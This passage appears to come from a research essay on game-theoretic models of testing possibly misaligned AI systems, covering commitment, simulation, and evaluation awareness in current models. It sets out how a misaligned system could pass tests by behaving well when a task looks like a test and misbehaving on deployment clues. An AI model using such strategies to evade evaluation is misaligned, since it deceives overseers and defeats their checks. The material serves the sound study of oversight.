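An evaluator that cannot recognise a harm can still limit how much of it a system can do. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) study a designer who knows that a risky treatment works for 40% of patients. The designer also knows a trait that splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks an AI how the trait relates to success. Suppose the treatment works for everyone in the smaller group and no one in the larger. A misaligned AI can report that it never works in the smaller group and works for two thirds of the larger. Since two thirds of 60% is 40%, the report fits everything the designer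 can check. The designer then treats everyone in the larger group, and none of them benefit.

Fudenberg and Liang's remedy is to restrict what the AI can influence. If a quarter of the patients need treatment and the AI sees only a trait that separates 1% of them from the rest, it can cause at most 1% to be treated wrongly. An aligned AI can then do correspondingly less good, so the designer has to weigh the harm prevented against the benefit lost. Tests under a fixed rule limit the harm that an evaluator would recognise, even when the evaluator doesn't know the system's motives, while restrictions limit the harm that the evaluator would miss.

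## Evaluators who cannot commit or must pay for tests

An evaluator that announces a deployment rule may want to break it after seeing the results. Take the earlier example with R = 1, G = 2 and a prior probability of misalignment of 0.8, and suppose the evaluator announces that it will run three tests and will not deploy the system if it fails any of them. The misaligned system then takes the good action 37.5% of the time. If the system fails a test, the evaluator knows it is misaligned, but deploying it still has an expected payoff of 0.375 × 2 − 0.625 = 0.125. Refusing to deploy it has a payoff of 0, so the evaluator does better by deploying it anyway.

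If the system foresees that the evaluator will deploy it whatever the results, it does best to take the bad action every time. But then the evaluator would rather not deploy it. Neither keeping the rule nor dropping it is stable. To find out what such an evaluator can achieve, we have to treat it as a second player and look for an equilibrium between it and the system.

### When no Nash equilibrium exists

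Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies, but copies that share no memory can use only behavioural strategies. The game may then have no equilibrium, as the footballer's penalty showed. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) give an example with absentmindedness in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*. A policeman tries to catch a driver who cannot tell two motorway exits apart. He waits either at the first exit or at the end of the road, and a camera catches her if she takes the second exit. She escapes if she takes the first exit while he is at the end of the road, or drives to the end while he is at the first exit. An escape is worth 1 to her and −1 to him, and a capture is worth 0 to both.

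Let p be the probability that she continues at an exit and q the probability that he waits at the first one. She escapes with probability

p²q + (1 − p)(1 − q).

For any fixed q above zero, this curve bends upwards in p, so its highest point is at p = 0 or p = 1. Randomising hurts her because it sometimes takes her to the camera. But if she always exits or always continues, the policeman goes where she will be. She then wants to do the opposite, so no pair of behavioural strategies is stable.

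### Multiselves equilibrium

Lambert and colleagues restore an equilibrium by extending the multiselves equilibrium from the driver's problem to games with several players. Each player can reconsider only its action at the current visit, as under CDT with thirding.

In the police game, the policeman is indifferent between his two positions when the driver is as likely to stay on the road as to take the first exit, so p² = 1 − p and p is about 0.62. The driver weights each exit by how often she reaches it, which makes continuing worth 2pq/(1 + p) and exiting worth (1 − q)/(1 + p). These are equal when q is about 0.45, so neither player gains from a single change.

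Lambert and colleagues prove that every finite game has such an equilibrium. Gilboa redrew the driver's problem with a separate agent for each visit to an information set, and their proof does the same for any game. The new game has perfect recall and an equilibrium in which all agents from the same information set use the same probabilities. These probabilities give the forgetful player's strategy. The proof uses thirding, and they leave open whether an equilibrium always exists under other rules for beliefs.

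A multiselves equilibrium can be a poor plan. In this one, the driver escapes only 38% of the time, although she would escape 55% of the time against the same policeman by always exiting. She cannot discover this by considering one exit at a time, but she would abandon the equilibrium if she could settle her whole strategy in advance. Lambert and colleagues accept this limit. They intend the concept for players who can reconsider their present action but cannot commit to a new plan, and suggest mixed strategies for players who can plan fully.

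The basic version also puts no limits on what players would do at points the equilibrium never reaches, so it allows empty threats. Suppose the driver can surrender before the chase, and the policeman threatens to ram her car if she doesn't. Each of them would lose 1 if he did. If she believes the threat, she surrenders and he never has to carry it out. But if she drove off, he would do better to chase her than to ram her. Lambert and colleagues define stricter versions, multiselves sequential and perfect equilibrium, that rule out this threat, and show that these always exist too.

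### Choosing a strategy before play

Halpern and Pass (2022), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, make the opposite assumption about control, that players choose a strategy before the game, remember it and are committed to it. The strategy they choose must remain optimal even at information sets they did not expect to reach. A player considering a switch partway through the game may consider only strategies that prescribe the same behaviour at points it cannot tell apart.

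In an equilibrium of this kind, a player may have to randomise twice, first by drawing one behavioural strategy from several and then again at each move. John Isbell showed in 1957 that some games have no equilibrium in either mixed or behavioural strategies alone, and Halpern and Pass prove that their version of sequential equilibrium always exists once players can combine the two. In the police game, the driver can toss a coin at home and then either always exit or always continue. The policeman also divides his time equally, and she escapes half the time.

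For copied AI systems, the choice between the two concepts depends on what the copies share. A system could act like Halpern and Pass's driver if it made a random draw before it was copied and every copy carried the result. If each copy can draw only for itself, the behavioural strategies of Lambert and colleagues are the better model. The initial draw does not help a system against an evaluator with a fixed rule, because the system's expected payoff is an average over the strategies it might draw and cannot exceed the payoff of the best one.

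### What testing achieves without commitment

Chen and colleagues apply the basic multiselves equilibrium to their delegation model. The evaluator now chooses the number of tests and its response to the results during the game, and is not bound by any earlier announcement. The system still forgets its earlier episodes.

If R is at most 1/G, the evaluator loses little by being unable to commit. In that case, a misaligned system takes the good action too rarely to be worth deploying, so the evaluator wants to reject it after a bad result anyway. For example, with R = 1/4 and G = 2, the evaluator's payoff under the strict rule is about 0.34 with one test and about 0.39 with two. It approaches the perfect-screening value of 0.4 as the number of tests grows, as it does with commitment.

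If R is greater than 1/G, the equilibrium must have γ = 1/(G + 1), where the evaluator is indifferent about deploying a system it knows to be misaligned. A higher γ leads to a contradiction because the evaluator would want to deploy every system, even after failed tests, and the misaligned system would respond by always taking the bad action. A lower γ also leads to a contradiction because the evaluator would reject every system that failed a test and would run as many tests as it could. With enough tests, this strict rule would push γ back above 1/(G + 1).

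With R = 1 and G = 2, that value is 1/3. Two tests under the strict rule are enough to produce it, since γ = 1/3 was the system's best plan in the earlier two-test example. Deploying a misaligned system that passes both tests is then worth (1/3) × 2 − 2/3 = 0 on average, so the evaluator earns the perfect-screening payoff of 0.4. The system's strategy is also optimal as a plan, so this equilibrium avoids the weakness of the police-game equilibrium.

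For most other payoffs, the strict rule makes γ too high to be stable, so the evaluator has to be a little lenient. With R = 3 and G = 2, for example, one test under the strict rule would give γ = 3/8. The evaluator can lower γ to 1/3 by deploying the system with probability 1/13 after a failed test. It is willing to do this because at γ = 1/3 it is indifferent about deploying a misaligned system.

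Chen and colleagues prove that an evaluator who cannot commit gets no more than the perfect-screening payoff in any equilibrium. The extra gain from disciplining therefore requires commitment. In the example, this gain raises the payoff from 0.4 to as much as 0.8.

### A random number of tests without commitment

If the evaluator can commit, using a random number of tests can approach the same best payoffs as forgetting, even though the system's memory stays intact. Chen and colleagues argue that without commitment the scheme is worthless, and the evaluator can do no better than act on its prior. They argue by backward induction, starting at the last possible episode and working towards the first.

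Suppose the evaluator never runs more than three tests. A system that remembers three tests knows that a fourth episode must be deployment, so if it is misaligned, it takes the bad action. The evaluator can foresee this, so after three good results it is willing to deploy only if the probability of misalignment is below G/(G + 1), which is 2/3 when G = 2.

Chen and colleagues then claim that good results cannot lower the probability that the system is misaligned. An aligned system passes every test, as does a misaligned one that is waiting for its chance, so three good results leave the probability at 0.8. A bad result raises it to 1. The evaluator therefore refuses to deploy the system after three tests.

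But then deployment can come after two tests at most. A system that remembers two tests knows that the third episode is the last one that could be deployment, and the same reasoning rules out deployment there. Repeating the argument rules out deployment after one test as well. The evaluator can then only choose whether to deploy an untested system. Deploying is worth −0.4, so it declines and gets 0. If the prior were 0.5, it would deploy every system untested and earn 0.5.

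The induction is sound if the system can predict the number of tests. If that number is random and hidden from the system, the claim that good results are not evidence of alignment can fail, because it depends on a misaligned system behaving well in every test before the last episode. When any episode might be deployment, the system may take the bad action early, and a clean record then counts as evidence of alignment.

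A game with at most one test, using the same payoffs, is enough to show this. Suppose that the evaluator secretly deploys the system at once with probability 1/3, and otherwise tests it and deploys it after a good result. In the first episode, the bad action gains the misaligned system 1 with probability 1/3. The good action costs it 1 with probability 1/3, and otherwise leads to a deployment in which it can gain 1, so it is worth −1/3 + 2/3 = 1/3 as well. The system is indifferent, so it is willing to take the good action a quarter of the time. The evaluator then expects

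0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × (0.25 × 2 − 0.75) = 0.2

from deploying at once, and 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 from testing first. It has no reason to change its odds either. This is an equilibrium without commitment or forgetting, and it gives the evaluator 0.2 where the induction predicts 0.

With at most three tests, an equilibrium of the same kind gives a payoff of 0.38, and the payoff approaches 0.4 as the maximum number of tests rises. Forgetting therefore adds less than Chen and colleagues conclude. In this example, it lets the evaluator get exactly 0.4 with two tests and follow a simple rule. Without forgetting, the evaluator has to randomise with exactly the right odds even though it is indifferent between the options, and the system has to expect those odds.

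### Paying for a simulation

The two-test equilibrium also breaks down if tests cost anything. At γ = 1/3, deploying a misaligned system is worth 0 on average, so the evaluator would earn the same 0.4 by deploying every system untested. It would therefore skip any test it had to pay for, and the system would then have no reason to behave well.

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to learn in advance what another will do. In its main example, Alice has $100,000 and is considering an AI assistant from a company called Bobble. If the assistant cooperates, Alice and Bobble gain $25,000 each. If it defects, Alice loses her $100,000 and Bobble gains $150,000. Without simulation, Alice expects the assistant to defect and declines to use it, so neither gains anything.

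Bobble now shares enough of the assistant's source code for Alice to simulate it, which costs her $7,000 per simulation. The assistant cannot tell that it is in a simulation, or at least cannot react to the fact. If Bobble always made it cooperate, Alice would trust it without paying for a simulation, and then Bobble would want it to defect. In equilibrium, both sides therefore randomise.

Simulating protects Alice from losing $100,000 when the assistant would defect, so it is worth exactly its price when the assistant defects 7% of the time. Bobble earns $25,000 by cooperating, whether or not Alice simulates. By defecting, it earns $150,000 if she trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates. Bobble is therefore indifferent between cooperating and defecting when Alice trusts blindly one time in six and simulates the other five. At these rates, Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains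 $25,000.

A lower price would make Bobble defect less often, but it would not make Alice simulate more often, because how often she simulates depends only on Bobble's payoffs, just as how often an inspector inspects in the inspection game depends only on the other player's payoffs. At $1,000, Bobble would defect 1% of the time and Alice would gain $23,750. Above $20,000, she could no longer profit from this arrangement. At every price there is also an equilibrium in which Bobble usually defects and Alice walks away without simulating, so the option to simulate makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

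The same kind of mixing solves the problem in the testing game. Suppose the two tests together cost 0.01 and the evaluator runs either both or neither. The misaligned system then takes the good action slightly less than a third of the time (about 32.9%), so catching it is worth the cost of the tests. The evaluator runs the tests more than 99% of the time and earns about 0.389. A small cost therefore does the evaluator little harm, provided the system cannot find out whether the evaluator has skipped the tests.

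### When simulation helps and when it harms

In the 2023 paper, Kovařík and colleagues consider games in which a lack of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation, meaning that both players would do strictly better than in any equilibrium without simulation if the simulated player could commit to one action. They prove that in almost all such games, if the cost of simulation is low enough, there is an equilibrium that both players prefer to every equilibrium without simulation.

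In other games, the effect of simulation depends on the conflict between the players. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, simulation can only help the simulator. For example, if Alice wins by guessing a number Bob has picked, being able to predict him helps her and hurts him.

Simulation can also harm the player who uses it, even when it is free and voluntary. Suppose that Alice chooses between up and down while Bob chooses between left and right, with these payoffs:

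| Alice's payoff, Bob's payoff | Bob plays left | Bob plays right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice plays up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Alice plays down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Bob plays left because it is better for him whatever Alice does, so she plays down. She gets 2 and he gets 1. If Bob expects Alice to simulate him and respond to what she sees, he can commit to playing right. Her best response is then up, which gives him 2 and her 1.

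Simulation can leave both players worse off if their cooperation depends on a secret. In another of the paper's examples, two partners can start a successful business, and one of them then protects the profits with a password. If the other partner can simulate the choice of password, he can steal the money. The first partner foresees the theft and refuses to start the business, so neither earns anything. Some parties may therefore be less willing to deal with an evaluator that can inspect a system completely.

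### If the simulation cannot predict the dice

These results assume that the simulation reveals the exact action the other player will take, including the outcome of any random draw. Testing an AI system reveals less if the system randomises afresh in each run. Even a thousand tests show only roughly how often the system takes the good action, not what it will do next.

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) examines a simulator that learns the probabilities of the other player's actions but not which action that player will draw. In the paper's version of the trust game, Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob's robot. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each earn $20,000, but if it defects, Bob keeps Alice's $100,000. Simulating the robot costs Alice $2,000.

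Bob would do better to send a robot that cooperates 99% of the time than one that always cooperates, since Alice would still lend to it after a simulation. For the same reason, he can lower the rate to 85%, where Alice's expected gain just covers the price of simulating. He can go lower still, because Alice cannot get the $2,000 back once she has paid it. She will still lend if the robot cooperates only 83.3% of the time and her expected gain from lending is zero. Alice can foresee that she will never recover the price, so she does not simulate. Without simulation Bob's robot defects, so she walks away.

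Alice's problem is again that she cannot commit. If she could bind herself to reject any robot that cooperates less than 95% of the time, Bob would send one that meets the standard. Because she cannot, she accepts any robot that leaves her slightly better off than refusing. The evaluator in the testing game is in the same position when it knows the system is misaligned, and in equilibrium it also gains nothing from deploying that system.

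Alice's position improves if she can trust the robot partially. Suppose a safer arrangement earns her and Bob $10,000 each if the robot cooperates, and she loses only $25,000 to Bob if it defects. After a simulation, she now prefers full trust only if the robot cooperates at least 88.2% of the time. Below that rate she switches to partial trust, which is worth much less to Bob, so he has a reason not to go lower. In equilibrium, Bob has a 92% chance of sending a robot that cooperates 88.2% of the time and an 8% chance of sending one that always defects. Alice simulates in about 31% of cases and otherwise trusts partially without simulating. On average, she gains about $3,400 and Bob gains about $17,200.

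An evaluator that can deploy a system in a limited form might use that option in the same way. Being able to restrict a system, rather than only reject it, can make a threat credible when the evaluator would otherwise not carry it out. Kovařík and colleagues prove the general result for games with several levels of trust, provided the simulated player values full trust highly enough.

Unpredictable draws also remove the harm in the password example, because a partner who learns only that the password is random cannot steal the money. The business can then go ahead. The best kind of simulation therefore depends on whether the main obstacle is distrust or the need for privacy.

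### Agents that simulate their own meeting

Two AI agents can also use simulation to build trust without an evaluator. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) considers agents in a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Before they act, the agents jointly watch a simulation of their own meeting. Like the copies in the testing game, the simulated agents care only about what happens in the real world.

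A single simulation achieves nothing. Agents who have watched it know that they are real and have no later behaviour to influence, so they defect, and the simulated agents know that they will.

The remedy is to let the simulated agents watch a simulation too, and so on at each level below. To keep the process from running forever, the device does not start another simulation with some probability, say 1%. The agents at the deepest level then act without having seen anything. The agents one level up see what happened and act, and this repeats at each level until the real agents act. Only the real agents' actions have payoffs, but an agent cannot tell whether it is real when it chooses its action.

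This set-up is equivalent to playing the same game repeatedly. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and the real meeting to the last, and no player knows which round will be last. If the device runs a further simulation with probability s, the probability that the agents have watched k simulations when they really meet is sᵏ(1 − s). Round k + 1 has the same weight in an infinitely repeated game where each round counts s times as much as the one before. Any pair of strategies therefore has the same expected payoffs in both games.

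The equivalence also holds from the point of view of an agent inside the process. When the agent acts, it knows how many simulations it has watched, and that number is different at every meeting in a run. The agent is therefore not absentminded when it chooses, so thirding and double halfing both give a probability of 1 − s that the present meeting is real.

Suppose that mutual cooperation is worth 3 to each agent, mutual defection is worth 1 to each, and a lone defection is worth 5 to the defector and 0 to the other agent. Both agents cooperate until they see a defection in any simulation, and defect after that. If the probability s that a meeting is simulated is 0.99, an agent that defects has a 1% chance of being in the real meeting and gaining 2. Otherwise, its defection causes the real agents to defect, which lowers its payoff by 2. Cooperation is stable whenever s is at least 1/2.

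The equivalence brings in the bad equilibria of repeated games along with the good ones. Mutual defection remains stable. One agent can also extort the other. For instance, it can defect whenever the number of simulations they have watched is a multiple of ten, demand that the other cooperate anyway, and threaten to defect forever if it refuses. More generally, if s is high enough, every combination of average payoffs that the game allows has an equilibrium that produces it, as long as each player gets more than the others could hold it to. In the prisoner's dilemma, this condition rules out any outcome that is worse for either player than mutual defection. In games where players can hurt each other more than they do in the ordinary equilibrium, recursive simulation can make everyone worse off.

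Kovarik and colleagues expect the bad equilibria to matter less in practice, because each party has to agree to act through an agent that the device can simulate, and would agree only if it expected to benefit. This argument depends on every party being free to refuse and correctly predicting which equilibrium they will reach.

The good equilibria also depend on the agents not knowing a limit to the simulation depth. If they know that the device never runs more than 100 simulations, agents who have watched 100 know that they are real and defect. Those who have watched 99 cannot change that outcome, so they defect too. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same reasoning repeats at every lower depth until no agent cooperates.

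## What partial clues do to a test

The testing results so far assume that nothing the system observes helps it tell a test from real use. In practice, a copy may notice an odd file name, a date, or a user whose story doesn't add up. Anything it observes that makes a test, or real use, more likely is a location clue. Clues free a misaligned system from using one probability everywhere. It can take the good action more often when a task looks like a test and the bad action more often when it looks real. (Clues may also help copies coordinate, which is a separate problem.)

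How much this harms the evaluator depends mainly on whether the clues that appear in real use ever appear in tests too.

### Clues that also appear in tests

Chen and colleagues prove that screening can work even when clues are very accurate. In their model, the system sees one of a finite number of possible clues at each task. Their condition, called full support in testing, is that every possible clue has a probability greater than some fixed ε > 0 in every test, regardless of earlier events or the number of tests. If this holds, an evaluator that deploys the system only after a clean record approaches the perfect-screening payoff as the number of tests grows.

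The proof starts from the system's break-even point, R/(R + 1). The system now chooses a separate probability of the good action for each clue. If all of these were above the break-even point, deployment would be worth less than nothing to it, and it would do better to fail the tests on purpose. So there must be at least one clue after which it takes the bad action with probability 1/(R + 1) or more. That clue keeps turning up in tests, so each test catches the system with probability at least ε/(R + 1). Its chance of passing N tests is therefore at most

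(1 − ε/(R + 1))^N,

which shrinks towards zero as N grows.

Chen and colleagues prove only the limit, but this bound also shows how many tests are enough. Six were enough without clues, but with clues and R = 1, the bound falls below 1% after 90 tests if ε = 0.1, 919 if ε = 0.01, and 9,209 if ε = 0.001.

The proof does not depend on how strongly a clue points to deployment, or on whether clues in successive tests are related. The seminar abstract on OxTalks accordingly describes the results as robust to "arbitrarily precise signals" about location. The proof does require that signals fall short of certainty, which even an arbitrarily precise signal can do.

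Chen and colleagues also work out an example with two clues, one suggesting a test and the other suggesting deployment. Suppose each location produces the matching clue 90% of the time, and R = 1. The system always takes the good action after the test clue. With 20 tests or fewer, it always takes the bad action after the deployment clue. If there are ten tests, it passes them all 35% of the time, compared with less than 0.04% without clues. With 100 tests, about ten will produce the deployment clue. The system then takes the good action after 35% of deployment clues, but it still passes all the tests only about once in 800 attempts.

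If the clues are right 99% of the time, the system has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests in a row and a 0.004% chance of passing 1,000. Better clues increase the number of tests needed, but enough tests can still catch the system.

### Clues that settle the question

The result changes when a clue can be conclusive. In what Kovařík and colleagues call a "truth-or-nothing" environment, taken from Chen and colleagues' appendix, the system either learns for certain whether a task is a test or real, or learns nothing about which it is. It learns this with probability Q_test in a test and Q_deploy in a real task. The system still has no memory of earlier tasks.

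As before, a misaligned system takes the good action when it knows it is in a test and the bad action when it knows it is deployed. It only has to choose γ, the probability of the good action when it sees no clue. If one bad result bars deployment, its expected payoff is

[Q_test + (1 − Q_test)γ]^N × [R − (R + 1)(1 − Q_deploy)γ],

and its best choice is

γ = N/(N + 1) × R/((R + 1)(1 − Q_deploy)) − 1/(N + 1) × Q_test/(1 − Q_test),

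or the nearest possible value if this is below 0 or above 1. The first part is the best reply without clues, divided by 1 − Q_deploy. More revealing deployments therefore raise γ, and more revealing tests lower it.

If real tasks often contain a clue that they are real, the system can wait for one before misbehaving. It will probably get a safe chance later, and a task without a clue is more likely to be a test. The system may therefore take the good action in every test.

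If the system can often recognise tests, a task without a clue looks real. If it can never recognise deployment, such a task is also its best opportunity to take the bad action. Suppose R = 1, Q_test = 0.9 and Q_deploy = 0. With up to 18 tests, the system takes the bad action every time it sees no clue, so each test has a 10% chance of catching it. With 100 tests, it passes only 0.2% of the time. Most of the tests are wasted because the system recognises them, but the rest still work.

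A system that misbehaves only after seeing a deployment clue passes every test. Deployment is then worth Q_deploy × R − (1 − Q_deploy) to it, which is positive if Q_deploy is above 1/(R + 1). Above that level, waiting for the clue defeats testing altogether. Below it, Chen and colleagues show that enough tests still screen almost perfectly, even though the deployment clue never appears in a test. So full support is sufficient for screening, but not always necessary.

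The table shows how often a misaligned system passes every test when one real task in ten reveals itself and no test does.

| System's gain from misbehaving, R | Share of revealing real tasks above which testing fails | Passes 1 test | Passes 10 tests | Passes 100 tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 28% | 0.1% | Almost never |
| 4 | 20% | 44% | 12% | Almost never |
| 9 | 10% | 50% | 39% | 37% |
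| 99 | 1% | 55% | 100% | 100% |

A system with more to gain can still benefit from waiting for a rarer clue. In the last row, adding tests makes the evaluator less likely to catch the system.

### A clue in one real task out of ten

The threshold disappears if the system loses nothing by behaving well. For example, the coding assistant might still get 1 from the bad action in deployment and 0 otherwise, but now have a single real task after its 1,000 tests. It never recognizes a test as a test, but it recognizes the real task as real with probability 0.1.

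If the assistant takes the good action until it sees a deployment clue, it passes every test and then has a 10% chance of seeing such a clue, so its expected payoff is 0.1. If it ignored clues and randomised as before, its expected payoff would be about 0.0004.

Combining the two approaches does not help. Taking the bad action in one of every 1,000 tasks that contain no clue would raise the value of deployment only from 0.1 to 0.1009, but would cut the chance of reaching deployment from 100% to 37%.

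With nine or more tests, a misaligned assistant behaves perfectly in all of them. Its record is then the same as an aligned assistant's, so a company that began with a 50% estimate of misalignment has the same estimate after 1,000 tests. Over 10,000 real tasks, with clues appearing independently, the misaligned assistant would introduce about 1,000 vulnerabilities, compared with about ten in the version without clues. With 1,000 tests, any clue that appears in more than one in 1,001 real tasks leads to a perfect test record.

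None of this contradicts the robustness theorem, because the deployment clue has probability zero in tests. Suppose the evaluator learns to fake this clue convincingly in 1% of tests. An assistant that knows this can no longer treat the clue as proof that it has been deployed. Its best plan is now to misbehave about one time in ten when it sees the clue, and its expected payoff falls from 0.1 to about 0.0037. It then passes the tests 37% of the time, but if deployed it misbehaves only 1% of the time. An assistant that doesn't know about the fakes would misbehave at the first one it saw and would pass less than once in 20,000 attempts.

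The assistant's payoff in the version with known fakes is ten times what it would get without clues, because the clue is ten times as likely in deployment as in a test. More generally, if no clue is more than k times as likely in deployment as in a test, the system's rate of bad actions in deployment is at most k times its rate in tests. If clues are also independent across tasks, the earlier ceiling on the expected number of vulnerabilities rises by at most a factor of k. For 1,000 tests and 10,000 real tasks, k = 10 raises the ceiling from about 3.7 to about 37. If a clue appears in deployment but never in tests, no such k exists, so the argument gives no ceiling.

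An average measure of how much the system knows about its location can miss this problem. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, bounds the difference between a system's expected loss in tests and in deployment by

B × √(2I),

where B is the largest possible loss and I is the mutual information between what the system sees and where it is. Mutual information is zero when the observations say nothing about location. The bound works for the present case if tests and real use are equally likely beforehand and an action counts as equally harmful in both. With a clue in one real task out of ten, it allows a difference of up to 27% of B, while the actual difference is 10%. With a clue in one real task in 1,000, it allows less than 3%. That sounds reassuring, but 10,000 real tasks would still contain about ten in which the system knew it was safe to misbehave.

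### Situations that a test cannot reproduce

A footnote to *Deployment Awareness Matters More Than Evaluation Awareness* says that full protection would require every situation the system meets in real use to have a test that looks identical to it. Some situations are too dangerous for this. *The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that a test of an untrusted system has to limit the harm it can do, while useful deployment has to give it some power to affect the world. Having that power can therefore itself be a clue. *Giving AIs safe motivations* calls the underlying problem "generalization without room for mistakes", meaning that a system must reject catastrophic options even though nobody can safely offer it those options as a test.

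Giving a test real access makes it more convincing but also more dangerous. *The perilous state of frontier AI* reports that a check of 141,006 evaluation runs found three in which Anthropic's model Claude had reached the production systems of real organisations. In one, harmful software the model released ran on 15 real systems.

Other situations cost too much to stage. In *If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?*, Vojta and Tomáš argue that the most important uses of AI often involve large amounts of detailed information about real people and organisations. An evaluator who invents such a setting has to keep every detail consistent with the rest and with what the system already knows. Vojta and Tomáš therefore conjecture that powerful systems will often be able to recognise real use. They have no formal proof, which would require a theory of how the cost of a test grows with the complexity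 of the task.

The passage of time can also reveal that a task is real. An evaluator may forget to include dates from a year ahead in tests, and a system in use for months may find traces of its own deployment. Real tasks might match the tests well at first but less well later.

Full support is also hard to verify. An evaluator could build one set of tests to resemble deployment and ask the system to tell it apart from ordinary tests, but both sets would still be tests. Evidence from real deployment arrives only after the decision to deploy. *Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift* proposes that trusted human experts, assisted by language models, try to tell tests from deployment instead, since they can examine both settings without the risk of letting an untrusted system explore them. If the experts fail, that is some evidence that systems of roughly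 expert human ability would fail too. According to the paper, systems well beyond that level will probably recognise tests anyway.

Showing that a system generally can't tell tests from deployment may not be enough. A strategic system's choice depends on whether a bad action could backfire and how much the system would gain from it. A commenter on *Deployment Awareness* suggests that a system might ignore the broader distinction and look for one particular workplace where it could do what it wants. In the testing game, R varies between tasks, and the system needs to recognise only some of the tasks where R is large.

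The evaluator can respond by limiting what the system sees, but must do so in deployment as well as in tests. If the evaluator cuts off internet access only during tests, having access proves that the system is deployed. Vojta and Tomáš suggest never giving a deployed system better data than a test could imitate. For instance, an evaluator who can fake only low-resolution video could lower the real camera's resolution to match. This can restore full support, but it makes the system less useful, and they doubt it will be practical for the most important tasks, which usually need the most information.

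### When information helps the evaluator

Giving the system more information can help the evaluator. Chen and colleagues return to the example with one clue suggesting a test and another suggesting deployment. They set G = 1 and R above 1, so that a misaligned system is worth deploying if it is disciplined enough. They find that with many tests, the evaluator gains when the deployment clue becomes more accurate. The system saves its bad actions for that clue, so a more accurate clue makes deployment more attractive to the system, and it behaves better to get deployed.

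They also conclude that a more accurate test clue hurts the evaluator, but this does not follow from their model. Their proof counts how the clue's accuracy changes the system's response to the deployment clue, but leaves out its direct effect on the test results. Under their formula for the best reply, the pass rate and the rate of good behaviour in deployment depend on the accuracies of the two clues only through k, the probability of seeing the deployment clue in deployment divided by the probability of seeing it in a test. Making either clue more accurate raises k, so both changes must affect the evaluator in the same direction, and with enough tests both help.

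Suppose R = 99 and the evaluator runs 100 tests. Without clues, each misaligned system is worth 0.13 to the evaluator on average, because the strict rule rejects most systems that would have behaved well 98% of the time. If tests produce the matching clue 90% of the time and deployment does so 70% of the time, k = 7 and the average rises to 0.27. The system passes 32% of the time instead of 14%, and still behaves well in 92% of deployments.

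But the evaluator could earn slightly more, 0.28, by running only 13 tests with no clues. The clues help here by making an overly strict set of tests easier to pass. If the evaluator wanted to keep misaligned systems out, the higher pass rate would hurt it.

Chen and colleagues also suggest telling the system whether it has already taken the bad action, which they expect to make it behave better when disciplining is worthwhile. But if one bad result bars deployment, the message doesn't change the system's best plan, because nothing it does after a bad result affects its payoff. If the rule forgives some bad results, the message can do harm. With R = 1, two tests and a rule that forgives one bad result, a system that gets no message takes the good action 23% of the time. With the message, it does so 39% of the time while its record is clean, but only 5% of the time after a bad action. The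 message raises the chance that the system is deployed and misbehaves from 32% to 35%, and lowers the chance that it is deployed and behaves well from 9.5% to 7.5%.

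## Whether current models can be kept uncertain

A misaligned system can sometimes pass every test if, in even a small share of its real tasks, it is sure that it has been deployed, so whether testing works depends on what actual models notice. Researchers have measured this by asking a model whether a conversation is a test, counting how often it mentions testing unprompted, and checking whether it behaves differently when it thinks it is in a test. One model can score very differently on these three measures, because it may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure.

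### Recognising a test when asked

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether twelve language models could tell if records of conversations and coding sessions came from tests or from real use. Of the 746 records, 413 came from tests. Each model answered up to five questions per record. Li and colleagues chose the questions separately for each model, because questions that worked well with one model sometimes gave results little better than chance with another.

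The reported measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real exchange. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older models. On a similar benchmark that Joe Needham and colleagues published in 2025, the best of nine models reached 0.83.

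An AUROC of 0.89 is well short of certainty. If a model's ratings have the same bell-shaped spread for tests and for real exchanges, this score corresponds to identifying each kind correctly about 81% of the time. In the testing game with R = 1, a misaligned system with clues of that quality would pass all of ten tests about 12% of the time and would almost never pass all of a hundred, so screening would still work. But AUROC is an average, so a model with even a modest score can still recognise a few real tasks with certainty.

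Models also mistake real work for tests. When six models judged real coding sessions, about half of their answers labelled the sessions as tests. Which model had done the work explained about 11% of the variation in the ratings, and all six judges rated sessions by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. False alarms help an evaluator who faces a strategic system, because a system that often mistakes real work for a test has fewer occasions when it judges it safe to misbehave.

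Li and colleagues treat a model's answer to a direct question as an upper bound on what it would notice unprompted, provided it answers honestly, which an untrusted model may not do. Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can examine that activity instead of asking. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could use this activity to distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts in each of the six models it covers, with an AUROC above 0.7. The information is therefore present inside these models, but they may not use it.

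### Mentioning a test unprompted

Many models reason in text before they answer, and evaluators can search this text for remarks about testing. Li and colleagues describe two results from 2025. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, found such remarks in up to a third of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs on tests for scheming. Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training.

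*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* appears to describe the same case and identifies the evaluator as Apollo Research and the model as Claude Opus 4.6.

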